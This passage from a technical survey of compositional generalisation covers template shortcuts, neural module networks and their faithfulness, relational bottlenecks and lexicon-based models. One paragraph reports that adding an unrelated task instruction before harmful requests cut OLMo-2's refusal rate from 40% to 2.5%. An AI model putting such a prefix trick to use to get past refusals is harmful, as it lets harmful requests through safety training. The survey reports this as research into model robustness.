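| Random words with the same parts of speech | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

Changing the template roughly halved accuracy, even though the pair of items and the correct answer stayed the same. Using antonyms made almost no difference when the template stayed the same, so the models' answers depended little on what the sentence meant. Larger models were no less affected.

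But parts of speech can't be the whole explanation. If they were, random words in the same pattern would have worked too, but accuracy with those was at most 24%. Shaib and colleagues give an example of a model answering "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but the table shows that such answers were uncommon. The other subject's template also brought different words with it, so some of the drop may come from unfamiliar wording. The paraphrases help separate the effect of the wording from that of the template. The largest model scored 84% on paraphrases with new grammar but only 40% with a template it had learned for another subject. For the smallest model the gap was much narrower, 53% against 42%.

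Shaib and colleagues also looked for this effect in models they hadn't trained. On a tweet-sentiment task that used synonyms of known instructions, OLMo-2 with 7 billion parameters scored 85% on familiar templates and 48% on others. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 69% and 36%. This evidence is weaker because they counted a template as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with its original wording, so the model would probably do better on close variants of it anyway. They also couldn't confirm that GPT-4o had trained on these templates.

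The effect may extend to safety training. OLMo-2 refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests, but only 2.5% when Shaib and colleagues put an instruction from another kind of task in front of each one. The added instruction also gave the model a different task, so its meaning may have mattered as much as its grammar. Random words with the same parts of speech as the instruction lowered the refusal rate to 21.5% when placed before the request, but raised it to 54.9% when placed after it.

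Such patterns matter more for a de-lexicalised model because they make up most of the remaining input. "Which NOUN VERB no more than NUM NOUN?" is already almost a syntactic template. Herzig and Berant's parser is partly protected because its first network outputs only slots, so it can't use a pattern to predict a particular recipe or restaurant. It could still learn to connect a pattern with the wrong logical form if the pattern always had one meaning in the training domains and another in the new domain.

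Shaib and colleagues recommend using more varied grammar within each subject, so that a template no longer identifies the subject. The Laya results suggest checking that the added sentences break the link between template and subject. A new template that appears in only one subject adds variety, but the model can learn it as another sign of that subject. Using the same templates across several subjects would make the shortcut give wrong answers during training, as the shifted names did.

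## Giving each module only the words it needs

De-lexicalisation hides the same words from the whole model. If a model consists of separate modules, designers can hide different words from each one. For the question "How many of the dogs are black?", the module that finds the dogs needs only the word "dogs", and the module that picks out the black ones needs only "black".

### Neural module networks

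In a neural module network, a parser turns the question into a program, such as `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))`, and then small neural networks called modules execute it on an image or a text. Here `find` should locate every dog, `filter` should keep the black ones, and `count` should return their number.

*Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design for questions about images. The program determines which modules run and how they connect, but not what each one computes. A module labelled `dog` cannot recognise dogs at first and must learn to do so from training on the final answers.

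Their full model also included an LSTM that bypassed the modules. It processed the whole question and made its own prediction, which the model averaged with the modules' prediction. Andreas and colleagues added it partly because their parser discarded details such as plurals, and partly so that the model could predict that a bear is brown when the image was unclear. On a dataset of questions about photographs, the modules alone scored 42.7%, an LSTM baseline without modules 48.8%, and the combination 54.8%.

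*Learning to Reason* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2017) later trained a network to predict the program. Each module receives its words through attention over the question. If all the weight is on "dogs", the module receives only that word's vector.

*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty et al., 2018) tested how much it matters which words a module receives. The models had to answer whether one letter or digit in an image was, for example, to the left of another. In the hardest version, each first object appeared with only one second object during training, and the test used all the other pairs. A network with one module for each of the three question words solved this version when the modules formed a tree. Two general-purpose networks, MAC and FiLM, got 13.7% and 34.7% of the test questions wrong.

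When the network had to learn which words each module should attend to, the modules often received a blend of several words and generalised poorly. Similarly, in the three of MAC's 15 runs where the error rate was only about 0.5%, separate units had learned to attend to the two object words. But single-word modules were not enough, because the same modules arranged in a chain did not solve the hardest version. The successful network also had its layout and word assignments built in, and *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) gives this advantage as a reason not to compare such networks directly with general-purpose ones.

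### How "car" comes to contain "red"

The modules in that experiment received plain word embeddings. Networks for ordinary language usually take their word vectors from a pre-trained Transformer, and a contextual vector for "car" in "red car" can already contain information about "red".

Suppose an image shows three cars, two of them red, and the program is `count(filter[red](find[car]))`. `find` should return all three cars, and `filter` should reduce them to the two red ones. If `find` uses the word "red" in its input, it can return only the red cars, which leaves `filter` with nothing to remove. The answer is still 2, so training doesn't correct the module, but the program no longer describes how the model computes the answer.

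*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) measures how often modules go wrong in this way. The paper calls a network module-wise faithful if each module outputs what a person reading the program would expect.

### Checking the intermediate outputs

The experiments used two tasks. In NLVR2, the model reads a sentence such as "All the dogs are black" and decides whether it is true of a pair of photographs. In DROP, it answers questions about a paragraph, such as who scored the longest touchdown in a football game.

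The image network uses LXMERT, a Transformer pre-trained on text and images together. For each image, an object detector proposes 36 boxes that may contain objects, and each module gives every box a probability of belonging to its output. The programs and the words each module should receive came from crowd workers' breakdowns of the sentences. The text network uses BERT and learns its own parser. Its modules spread probability over the words, numbers or dates in the paragraph.

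Experts drew the boxes that each module should return for 536 NLVR2 examples, and annotators marked the correct stretches of text for 215 DROP questions. Both evaluations used correct programs, so parsing mistakes did not affect the results.

On images, a module selects each box to which it gives a probability above 0.5. A selected box is correct if its overlap with an annotated box is more than half of the area the two cover together. Precision is the share of selected boxes that are correct, recall is the share of annotated boxes that the module found, and F1 is their harmonic mean. Because the detector's boxes do not always match the annotated ones, the highest possible F1 is 0.89.

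For text, the measure is

I = −Σ ln(P_s) (over all correct spans s)

where P_s is the total probability that the module gives to the words in span s. Lower is better. If a paragraph mentions three field goals and `find[field goal]` divides its probability equally between them, I is 3 × ln 3, or about 3.3. If it puts 94% on the longest field goal and 3% on each of the others, I rises to about 7.1. The lowest possible score depends on the number of spans, so a score is easier to interpret in comparison with another model's than by itself.

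### Restricting the image modules

LXMERT without modules reached 71.7% accuracy on NLVR2. The module networks did slightly worse, and their faithfulness varied widely.

| Version | Accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) | Faithfulness of `find` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-count | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Sum-count | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Graph-count, other words removed | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 |
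| Graph-count, pre-trained modules | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Graph-count, both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 |

The first three rows differ only in the `count` module. Layer-count receives the visual features of the boxes, weighted by the probabilities from the module before it, and passes them through a small neural network. It can therefore learn to recognise dogs itself, which leaves `find` with little to learn. In one example it gave the right count, three, even though the probabilities from `find` were meaningless for most boxes.

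Sum-count adds the probabilities and has no access to the visual features. If the probabilities add up to 5 and the correct count is 3, training can reduce the error only by changing the outputs of the earlier modules. But Sum-count counts a dog twice if two boxes overlap on it, and it counts twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each as one object. Graph-count, which also has no access to the visual features, corrects for overlaps and low probabilities with fewer than 300 parameters. It was as faithful as Sum-count and recovered some of the lost accuracy.

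The next change gives the modules decontextualised word representations. For `find[dogs]`, Subramanian and colleagues blank out every word except "dogs", then run LXMERT on what remains to compute the module's input. They blank out the other words before encoding because the vectors for "dogs" and for the boxes could otherwise contain information from those words.

This raised average recall from 0.39 to 0.51 but lowered precision from 0.37 to 0.29. One would expect recall to rise if `find` had been leaving out objects that didn't match the rest of the sentence. In one example, `find[llamas]` selected none of the llamas in an image, presumably because the sentence mentioned eating and these llamas weren't eating. Without the other words, it selected them correctly. The modules also selected more wrong boxes, which lowered precision, and overall accuracy fell by 2.3 points.

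### The share that came from extra labels

The last change adds supervision rather than a restriction. Before training on NLVR2, Subramanian and colleagues trained `find` and `filter` on another dataset, using questions such as "Are there any red cars?" and labels showing which boxes were correct. This raised faithfulness from 0.28 to 0.36 without lowering accuracy.

Changes to the architecture alone therefore raised faithfulness from 0.11 to 0.33 but lowered accuracy by 3.9 points. Adding supervision raised faithfulness to 0.47 and recovered 1.4 points of accuracy. Removing the other words also helped more with pre-training, adding 0.11 to faithfulness, compared with 0.05 without it. How much each change contributed depends on the scoring. When Subramanian and colleagues stopped penalising selected boxes that partly overlapped a correct one, pre-training and removing words each gave 0.47,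 and together they gave 0.62. They report no version that combines pre-training with Layer-count, so their results don't show whether supervision would have been enough with an unrestricted `count`.

Some of the remaining errors come from a lack of training examples rather than from shortcuts. Common objects had much higher scores than rare ones, with 0.71 for `find[dogs]` and 0.05 for `find[safety pin]`. A module trained on very few safety pins will do badly whatever words it receives.

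### Bypass modules and missing modules in text

Most of the DROP network's modules come from *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text* (2019), which acknowledges that such networks can express fewer kinds of reasoning than less structured models. Subramanian and colleagues added `extract-answer`, which predicts the answer directly from BERT's vectors. A program can consist of this module alone, so the network can bypass the other modules on questions they cannot handle.

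| Version | Answer F1 | Faithfulness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No programs in training, with `extract-answer` | 63.5 | 9.5 |
| No programs in training, without `extract-answer` | 60.8 | 6.9 |
| Programs for some training questions | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| The same, without sorting and comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 |
| Programs and supervised module outputs | 65.7 | 6.5 |

Whenever the parser chooses the `extract-answer` bypass, the other modules get no training from that question, and BERT learns to do more of the reasoning internally. Removing the bypass made the other modules more faithful but lowered the answer score by 2.7 points.

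Leaving out a necessary module can cause a similar problem. The program for the longest touchdown should be `find-max-num(find[touchdown])`. Without `find-max-num`, `find[touchdown]` has to select only the longest touchdown instead of all of them. Subramanian and colleagues describe the resulting score of 8.4 as a deterioration. It is worse than the 6.5 of the version with supervised outputs but better than the 11.2 of the version without them, so it supports their argument only if the version with missing modules also had supervised outputs.

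Supervision had a clearer effect. Simple rules picked out the numbers and dates that two of the modules should return, and training on these improved the faithfulness score from 11.2 to 6.5 (lower is better) while slightly raising the answer score. The faithfulness score for `find` improved from 13.7 to 7.6, even though the labels were for other modules. Subramanian and colleagues did not try removing context on DROP, so their evidence for that method comes only from images.

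More faithful modules did not always generalise better. On three tests with new kinds of NLVR2 programs, the least faithful network tended to do best. On DROP, the models trained on questions about maximums and "greater than" and were then tested on minimums and "less than", with correct programs supplied throughout. Supervising the module outputs raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3. Both versions used BERT's full contextual vectors, so this gain is evidence for supervision, not for a bottleneck.

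### Making modules agree across questions

Training can also discourage a module from using the context it receives. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021) found in *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models* that, on DROP, the `find` module often returned only the longest or shortest field goal when the question asked for it. The BERT vectors for "field goal" evidently contained enough of the question to make the later sorting step unnecessary. But on counting questions, the same module has to return every field goal.

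Their remedy uses pairs of questions about the same paragraph. "What was the shortest field goal?" and "How many field goals were scored?" both contain `find[field goal]`, so an extra term in the training error penalises any difference between its two outputs. The method needs the programs but no labels for the correct output. It improved the faithfulness score, where lower is better, from 46.3 to 13.0 and raised the answer score from 70.3 to 73.5. When the test used unfamiliar types of program and supplied the correct programs, scores rose by about 12 points on both test sets.

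The choice of pairs matters because the model can give the same wrong output for both questions in a pair. Gupta and colleagues linked questions through constructed ones such as "What were the field goals?", which needed no answer. When they linked only "longest" and counting questions, `find` could avoid the penalty by returning the longest field goal for the constructed question too, and faithfulness on a smaller test (lower is better) improved only from 110.4 to 99.2. Adding "shortest" questions made this much harder, since one output cannot be both the longest and the shortest field goal. Faithfulness then improved to 25.9, and the score on counting questions rose from 36.2 to 58.8.

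### When separate inputs still allow wrong concepts

Limiting a module's input can force it to learn the intended concept, but does not always do so. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews a related problem in models where a neural network identifies concepts and fixed logical rules derive the answer from them. For example, a model might have to add the digits in two images, each showing a 0 or a 1. A network that reads both images together can give each image the other's label without changing any sum. If a single network reads the images one at a time, only the correct labels give the right sum for every pair.

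But if the task is to say whether the digits differ, the same network can call every 0 a 1 and every 1 a 0 and never make a mistake. Processing each image separately keeps the network from confusing one image with another, but it can still swap the labels. Marconato and colleagues conclude that architecture alone cannot, in general, rule out such errors. Labelling the concepts is more effective but expensive. According to *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), very few labels may be enough if the model compares each input with labelled examples of the concepts.

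### Building meanings from the words in each phrase

Subramanian and colleagues relied on people to decide which words each image module should receive. *Latent Compositional Representations Improve Systematic Generalization in Grounded Question Answering* (Bogin, Subramanian and colleagues, 2020) introduces Grounded Latent Trees (GLT), a model that learns from final answers alone how to divide the question.

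GLT starts with a plain embedding for each word and the probability that the word refers to each object in the image. It then works upwards to longer spans, meaning any run of neighbouring words. To represent the span from word i to word j, it tries every place k where the span could divide in two:

h_ij = Σ α_k f(h_ik, h_kj) (over all split points k)

Here h_ik and h_kj are the vectors of the two parts, f combines them, and α_k is the weight the model gives to that split. Since f receives only the two parts, the vector for "red cube" cannot contain information from the rest of the question.

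The model also combines the objects that the two parts refer to. It can keep one part's objects, take the objects in both or in either, or use a visual module for relations such as "left of". To find the objects in both, it takes the lower of the two probabilities, so an object with a probability of 0.9 for "red" and 0.8 for "cube" has 0.8 for "red cube". The only exception to the isolation is a rule that lets a pronoun in a second sentence refer to the objects of the first.

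Bogin and colleagues trained GLT on CLEVR, a dataset of questions about computer-generated shapes, and tested it on questions that combine familiar phrases in new ways. The test questions came from *CLOSURE* (2019), which warns that accuracies of 97–99% on CLEVR can mislead readers about what models understand.

| Model | CLEVR | CLOSURE |
|---|---|---|
| GLT | 99.1% | 96.1% |
| MAC | 98.5% | 72.4% |
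| FiLM | 97.0% | 60.1% |
| Module network, predicted programs | 98.0% | 71.3% |
| Module network, correct programs | 98.0% | 94.4% |

The last two rows suggest that the module network failed mainly because it predicted the wrong programs. Its modules worked well in new combinations when the network was given the correct programs. GLT has no separate program predictor, so it avoids this source of error.

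To test whether withholding context mattered, Bogin and colleagues passed the words through one Transformer attention layer before GLT combined them. Accuracy barely changed on CLEVR but fell from 96.1% to 87.5% on CLOSURE. The standard deviation across runs also rose from 2.7 to 12.1 points, so context made the model less reliable but probably did not harm every run. In another version, an LSTM processed each span's words in order instead of combining the vectors of its parts. This version scored 83.5%, with little variation, even though it still represented each span without using the rest of the question. GLT's success therefore depended on how it combined phrases as well as on withholding context.

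The gap was larger on an arithmetic test. The expressions contained eight numbers joined by plus and times signs. The signs at three positions never changed in training, and each was replaced by the opposite sign in the test. A Transformer could ignore those signs in training and still get every answer right. It scored 100% on expressions like those in training and 2.9% on the changed ones, where GLT scored 98.4%. GLT builds the same vector for "3 × 4" wherever it appears, so it cannot learn a separate rule for each position.

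Unfamiliar combinations are sometimes a less strict test. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers on the final outputs of short sequences of functions, such as sorting letters and keeping only vowels. The models appeared to handle new sequences, but mostly those that gave the same results as sequences from training. Accuracy fell to near zero on sequences with no such equivalent. Equivalent sequences are unlikely to explain GLT's arithmetic score, because changing a plus to a times sign usually changes the answer.

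GLT's intermediate outputs were also mostly correct. Its trees contained 81.6% of the phrases that any valid reading of a CLOSURE question must include, and the objects GLT selected for those phrases had an average F1 of 94.7%. These scores can't be fairly compared with Subramanian and colleagues' because the images were much simpler than the photographs in NLVR2.

The model can still, in principle, answer without selecting the right objects, because its final layer receives the vector for the whole question as well as the features of the selected objects. Bogin and colleagues regard this as useful for questions such as "What is the most common shape?". Answering that question requires grouping the objects by shape and comparing the groups, but no phrase in it refers to any of those groups.

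## Separating the roles of words from their content inside the network

The modules in the previous section received fewer words but still received the content of those words, which some tasks don't require. To tell that "wo fe wo" follows the same pattern as "ga ni ga", a listener only has to notice that the third syllable matches the first and the second is different. If a network passes on only such comparisons, the part that learns the rule can't easily tie that rule to the syllable "ga".

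In some networks, one part encodes individual items, such as words or images, and the part that reasons about them receives only the relations between them. Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023) call this design a relational bottleneck in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*.

### One matrix for many sets of items

The designs in this family calculate a relation as the dot product of two vectors:

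R_ij = ⟨φ(xᵢ), ψ(xⱼ)⟩

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the items, φ and ψ are encoders that turn them into vectors, and the angle brackets stand for the dot product. If φ and ψ are the same encoder, R_ij measures similarity. Two different encoders can also represent directional relations, such as "greater than", because swapping the items can change the result.

Suppose the input is dog, cat, dog, and a single encoder turns "dog" into (1, 0, 0, 0) and "cat" into (0, 1, 0, 0). These vectors are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and their dot product is 0. The relation matrix is:

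| | dog | cat | dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| cat | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| dog | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If "plane" becomes (0, 0, 1, 0) and "car" becomes (0, 0, 0, 1), the sequence plane, car, plane gives the same matrix. A later layer that has learned to output "ABA" for this matrix will therefore give the right answer for this sequence, even if neither word appeared in training. The sequence dog, cat, cat gives a different matrix, whose last two rows are the same.

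This works only if the encoder gives unfamiliar items clearly different vectors. If the vectors for "plane" and "car" had a dot product of 0.95, the matrix would be almost the same as the one for three identical items.

Content can also leak through the formula, so the bottleneck makes content harder to use but doesn't make it unavailable. If ψ returned the same vector c for every item, R_ij would equal ⟨φ(xᵢ), c⟩, which depends only on xᵢ and could reveal which item it is. Even a single encoder could mark an item by the length of its vector, because the dot product of a vector with itself is its squared length. Webb and colleagues call the dot product "inherently relational", but they point out that with two encoders it can approximate any function of two items.

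### A memory of items and labels

*Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory* (Webb, Sinha and Cohen, 2020) introduced the emergent symbol binding network (ESBN). An encoder turns each image into a vector, and a separate LSTM, the controller, produces a label to go with it. The network stores the vector and label as a pair in memory. The controller never receives the image vectors.

When a new image arrives, the network compares the image's vector with the image vectors in memory. It retrieves an average of their labels, weighted by similarity, and a confidence value for the match. Only the averaged label and the confidence value pass through the bottleneck.

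Given the sequence dog, cat, dog, the network first stores the dog with label 1. When the cat arrives, the controller receives label 1 with low confidence, because it is the only label in memory. The network then stores the cat with label 2. The second dog matches the first, so the controller receives label 1 with high confidence. The sequence plane, car, plane would produce the same labels and, if the vectors are equally distinct, the same confidence values. In the real network, the labels are vectors, and training determines what they contain.

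Webb, Sinha and Cohen used images of 100 written characters. They trained networks on problems with some of the characters and tested them on problems with the others. In the first task, the network decides whether two characters are the same. In the second, it chooses the pair that has the same relation (same or different) as a given pair. In the third, it finds the missing member of a set of three. In the fourth, it completes a row so that it follows the pattern of the row above, such as ABA.

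| Task | Chance | Transformer, 50 training characters | ESBN, 50 | Transformer, 5 | ESBN, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different | 50% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Matching pairs | 50% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 79.8% | 95.0% |
| Missing member | 25% | 95.0% | 99.0% | 32.1% | 99.7% |
| Matching patterns | 25% | 97.1% | 99.6% | 67.1% | 99.2% |

After training on 50 characters, the Transformer also handled new characters well. The ESBN's advantage appears with fewer training characters, when the problems are easier to memorise. With only two training characters, which allow just four same-or-different problems, the ESBN still scored 100%, while the Transformer scored 72.3%.

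An external memory alone doesn't explain the result. A Neural Turing Machine also has one but doesn't keep images and labels apart, and it scored 64.9% on matching patterns after training on five characters. In an earlier paper, *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning*, Sinha, Webb and Cohen (2020) found that such a network barely improved on an LSTM, even though it read its memory the same way as the ESBN.

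The ESBN's accuracy depended on normalisation as well as the bottleneck. Before comparing the images in a problem, every network in the table normalised their vectors across the problem, roughly by subtracting their average and rescaling the result. Without this step, the ESBN trained on five characters fell to 51.0% on matching pairs and 62.0% on missing members, though it still scored 95.2% on matching patterns. The Transformer fell to 38.6% on matching patterns. If a problem consists of two identical images, subtracting their average leaves zero for both, so the normalisation already does part of the comparison.

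### Passing on the whole matrix

The ESBN makes its comparisons one image at a time. Kerg, Mittal and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks*, simplified this design. Their model, CoRelNet, calculates the similarities between all pairs of images at once, as a matrix. It applies a softmax to each row and passes only the result through the bottleneck to a small network that gives the answer.

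They trained the networks on shapes made of five squares and tested them on shapes made of six. Guessing would score 50% on each task in the table except the last, where it would score 25%.

| Task | CoRelNet | Transformer | ESBN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the two rows follow the same pattern? | 97.7% | 50.3% | 81.1% |
| Are the two objects the same? | 94.7% | 96.3% | 60.9% |
| Is the darker object on the left? | 99.2% | 96.0% | 49.9% |
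| Do they share colour, shape, both or neither? | 47.2% | 89.1% | 31.2% |

CoRelNet far outperformed the Transformer on the row patterns, where the Transformer did no better than chance, but it did much worse on colour and shape. CoRelNet uses one similarity value for each pair to represent both whether the colours match and whether the shapes match, while the Transformer keeps the features themselves.

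The ESBN did worse than the Transformer on every task in the table except the row patterns, so a relational bottleneck doesn't guarantee good results. Webb and colleagues argue that CoRelNet is easier to train because the error signal doesn't have to travel back through many steps.

CoRelNet's success at identifying the darker object suggests that some content passed through the bottleneck. Swapping the two objects changes the correct answer but not their similarity to each other, so the network must have used other entries in the matrix. These entries compare each object with itself or with the blank squares around it, and can reveal how bright the object is.

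CoRelNet also handles only relations between pairs of items. Altabaa and Lafferty (2023), in *Learning Hierarchical Relational Representations through Relational Convolutions*, extend the idea to larger groups by comparing blocks of the relation matrix with learned templates, much as a convolutional network compares patches of an image with its filters. The outputs can then serve as items for another round of comparisons.

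### Replacing the content in attention

A Transformer's attention weights already form a relation matrix, but the vectors they average contain the words' content. Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors and Relational Cross-Attention*, keep the weights and replace those vectors with symbols, which identify the items without describing them. The new vector for item i is

Aᵢ = Σ R̄_ij s_j (over all items j)

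where R̄_ij is the attention weight and s_j is the symbol for item j. In the simplest version, the first item always has the symbol s₁, the second s₂, and so on. If the attention is sharp enough to fall only on matching items, then for dog, cat, dog the first and third vectors are both ½s₁ + ½s₃, and the second is s₂. Plane, car, plane gives the same three vectors. These mixtures of symbols are all that crosses the bottleneck.

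A module built this way, called an Abstractor, can use a different set of weights for each kind of relation, so it can compare colour and shape separately. It also uses different encoders for the two items in a pair, so it can represent an order. Altabaa and colleagues put 64 random vectors in an arbitrary order and trained networks on half of the possible pairs to tell which vector came first. The Abstractor learned to order new pairs. The standard CoRelNet, with one encoder and no blank squares for reference, couldn't learn the task, but a version with two encoders could.

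In another experiment, the networks had to sort ten objects from a set of 48. The Abstractor needed far fewer examples than a standard Transformer. It also needed far fewer than an otherwise identical network with ordinary attention in place of the symbols, so the gain came from the symbols and not from extra layers. But the test sequences contained the same 48 objects as the training sequences, so the experiment did not test whether the Abstractor can sort objects it has never encountered.

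### Two vectors for each word

A relation matrix can show that a sentence repeats a word, but not whether to translate the word as JUMP or WALK. Designs for language therefore keep the content but restrict how the network can use it. The network chooses which word to translate next from the words' roles, and uses content only to translate the chosen word.

Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*, gave each word in a SCAN command two vectors:

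- The content vector comes from the word alone.
- The role vector comes from a bidirectional LSTM that has read the words before and after it, but not the word itself.

At each step, the decoder compares its state with the role vectors to calculate attention weights, then chooses an action from the weighted average of the content vectors. The role vector of "jump" in "jump twice" is the same as that of "walk" in "walk twice". If the decoder has learned to attend to that position twice, it can produce JUMP JUMP without having been trained on that combination.

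The separation isn't complete. The LSTM reads "jump" before it produces the role vector for "twice", so the identity of the verb can still affect where the decoder attends.

On the "jump" split, where "jump" appears in training only on its own, the model averaged 78.4% accuracy over 25 runs, with a median of 91.0%. A comparable recurrent network with attention averaged 12.5%, and a convolutional network 69.2%. The model's runs ranged from nearly perfect to almost complete failure, perhaps because small differences in how it encodes "jump" have large effects. On commands with longer translations than those in training, the model scored 15.2%, slightly below the recurrent network's 18.1%.

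When Akyürek and Andreas (2021) reran the model for *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling*, it averaged 57% on the "jump" split, lower than first reported. They attribute the difference to Russin and colleagues having discarded runs with 0% test accuracy. Russin and colleagues instead describe excluding runs whose training accuracy never rose above 10%. On COGS, the model scored 15% in the reruns, compared with 51% for an ordinary LSTM.

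### Which path lets the shortcut back in

Russin and colleagues also tested versions in which information could cross between the streams. In one, an extra LSTM added context to the content vectors. In another, the decoder could use the role vectors directly when choosing an action.

| Version | Random split | "Jump" split |
|---|---|---|
| Separate streams | 100.0% | 78.4% |
| Context in the content vectors | 99.3% | 42.3% |
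| Role vectors also used for output | 99.3% | 88.7% |

Adding context to the content vectors roughly halved accuracy on the "jump" split but hardly changed it on the random split. In training, "jump" never appears with another word, so a vector that mixes "jump" with "twice" is unlike anything the decoder has learned to translate.

Giving the decoder the role vectors did not do the same damage. Russin and colleagues suggest that the model made little use of them because the content vectors already made the translation easy. The difference between 88.7% and 78.4% is small compared with the variation between runs, so it isn't evidence that the extra path helped. These results suggest that an extra path can be harmless if a simple, context-free path to the right answer remains.

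### Roles chosen by hand

In *Systematicity Emerges in Transformers when Abstract Grammatical Roles Guide Attention*, Chakravarthy, Russin and O'Reilly (2022) built the same separation into a Transformer. One stream contains roles and determines all the attention weights, while the other contains words and supplies the vectors that attention averages. Only the role stream receives information about word order.

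They assigned the roles by hand. The verbs "jump", "walk", "run" and "look" shared one role, and every other word had its own. The role stream therefore receives a placeholder for the verb, while the verb itself is still available in the other stream.

| Version | "Jump" split |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | 0.2% |
| Words in both streams | 2.8% |
| Roles in the role stream | 16.2% |
| The same, with small attention weights set to zero | 85.6% |
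| The same, with extra training on output roles | 87.4% |
| Roles with both additions | 92.7% |

Separating the streams barely helped when the role stream received words, because attention could then depend on the particular verb. Even with the right roles, separation alone reached only 16.2%. Softmax gives every word some weight, so a little content from each one gets through, and removing weights below 0.08 helped considerably. The extra training taught the role stream to predict the role of each action in the output, which is also a form of supervision.

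Much of the difficulty of the "jump" split is discovering that "jump" behaves like "walk". The shared role gives the network this information in advance, so the experiment shows what a Transformer can do with the correct roles, not that it can find them. Giving the same role to more words, such as "left" and "right", made the results worse because the role stream could no longer make necessary distinctions.

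Passing this test doesn't require a strict separation either. Chakravarthy and colleagues list a score of 98.3% for an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, a pre-trained Transformer without separate streams.

### A lexicon beside the decoder

Akyürek and Andreas left the ordinary LSTM encoder and decoder in place and added a lexicon, a table that translates individual words without context. The probability that the next output token is w becomes

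p(w) = g × p_write(w) + (1 − g) × Σ α_j L(x_j, w) (over all input words x_j)

Here p_write is the decoder's ordinary prediction, α_j is the attention on word x_j, and L(x_j, w) is the lexicon's probability of translating that word as w. The model calculates the gate, g, at each step to control how much weight the ordinary prediction gets.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the decoder puts 95% of its attention on "jump" but gives JUMP a probability of 1%, because it has never produced JUMP in a longer sequence. If the lexicon translates "jump" as JUMP with certainty and g is 0.1, the combined probability is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%.

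Akyürek and Andreas built the lexicon from the training data before training the network, then kept it fixed. For each output token, their simplest method looks for an input word that appears in exactly the examples whose output contains that token. It relaxes this condition when several words share a translation, as "bless" and "blessed" do in COGS.

With this lexicon, average accuracy rose from 0% to 92% on the "jump" split and from 51% to 82% on COGS. The lexicon also helped with ordinary text. On a small English–Chinese translation task, the best version raised the BLEU score from 24.2 to 25.5 overall, and from 17.5 to 19.6 on sentences with an English word that appeared only once in training.

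The lexicon can also contain a shortcut. The "around right" split leaves that combination out of the training data, so "around" always appears with "left" there. Three more elaborate lexicon-building methods linked "around" to the action for turning left. Accuracy with those lexicons was at most 2%, compared with 9% for the LSTM without a lexicon. The simple method reached 95%. It avoids this link because the action also appears in examples without "around", and "left" accounts for it in all of them.

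Akyürek and Andreas also tried learning the lexicon together with the rest of the network, starting with equal probabilities for all translations. This model scored only 56% on COGS. The ordinary decoder already fits the training data, so the lexicon receives little training signal, much like a latent graph on top of a strong encoder. The lexicon therefore had to be useful before training began, although the ordinary decoder didn't have to be blocked.

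### Output tokens first, order second

A lexicon helps with words in new positions, but not with new sentence structures. *Compositional Generalization without Trees using Multiset Tagging and Latent Permutations* (Lindemann, Koller and Titov, 2023) instead uses a model that first predicts which output tokens each word contributes, ignoring their order, and then arranges all the tokens into a sequence.

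In "The girl slept", the word "slept" might contribute the tokens `sleep` and `agent` and a variable. The model learns these contributions without labels. It estimates how many copies of every possible output token each word provides, and training adjusts the estimates so that their totals match the token counts in the correct output.

A second network then scores every possible step from one token to another. The best order is the one with the highest total score among those that use each token exactly once. Finding it exactly would take too long for all but short sequences, so the model solves an approximate version of the problem, which also lets backpropagation pass through the solution.

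Both networks use RoBERTa, a pre-trained Transformer that takes the entire sentence as input. The design therefore limits only the decisions each stage can make.

The table gives accuracy on COGS, with the three structural cases first.

| Model | Subject phrases | Nested clauses | Nested phrases | Lexical cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with lexicon | 0% | 0% | 1% | 96% | 82% |
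| T5 | 0% | 13% | 18% | 99% | 86% |
| Two-stage model | 9% | 79% | 85% | 97% | 92% |

The LSTM with a lexicon got almost all its correct answers on lexical cases. The two-stage model did much better on nested structures without building a tree, although RoBERTa's vectors may contain tree-like information. It still mostly failed on phrases that modify a subject. Some of its answers there were equivalent to the reference but listed the conditions in a different order, and counting them as correct raised accuracy to 33%. In about half of the cases with these phrases, the first stage had already predicted the wrong tokens.

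The second stage can also learn an order that gives the right output for the wrong reason. In "Emma knew that James slept", both verbs contribute an `agent` token. Swapping the two tokens leaves the output unchanged, so the model can't learn from this sentence which verb each token came from. But in "Emma knew that James slid", the sliding happens to James, so "slid" contributes `theme`. A model that had learned the swapped order would treat Emma as the one affected by "knew". During training, the model moves towards whichever correct order is closest to its current prediction, and no label rules out the swap.

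Lindemann and colleagues also tested the model on ATIS, a dataset of real questions about flights. On questions like those in training, it scored 76.7%, while BART, a pre-trained Transformer, scored 87.0%. On questions requiring longer logical forms, it scored 41.4% and BART scored 19.0%. The gain didn't depend on pre-training. With an LSTM in place of RoBERTa, the two-stage model still scored 38.8% on the longer forms, compared with 5.0% for an ordinary LSTM encoder and decoder.

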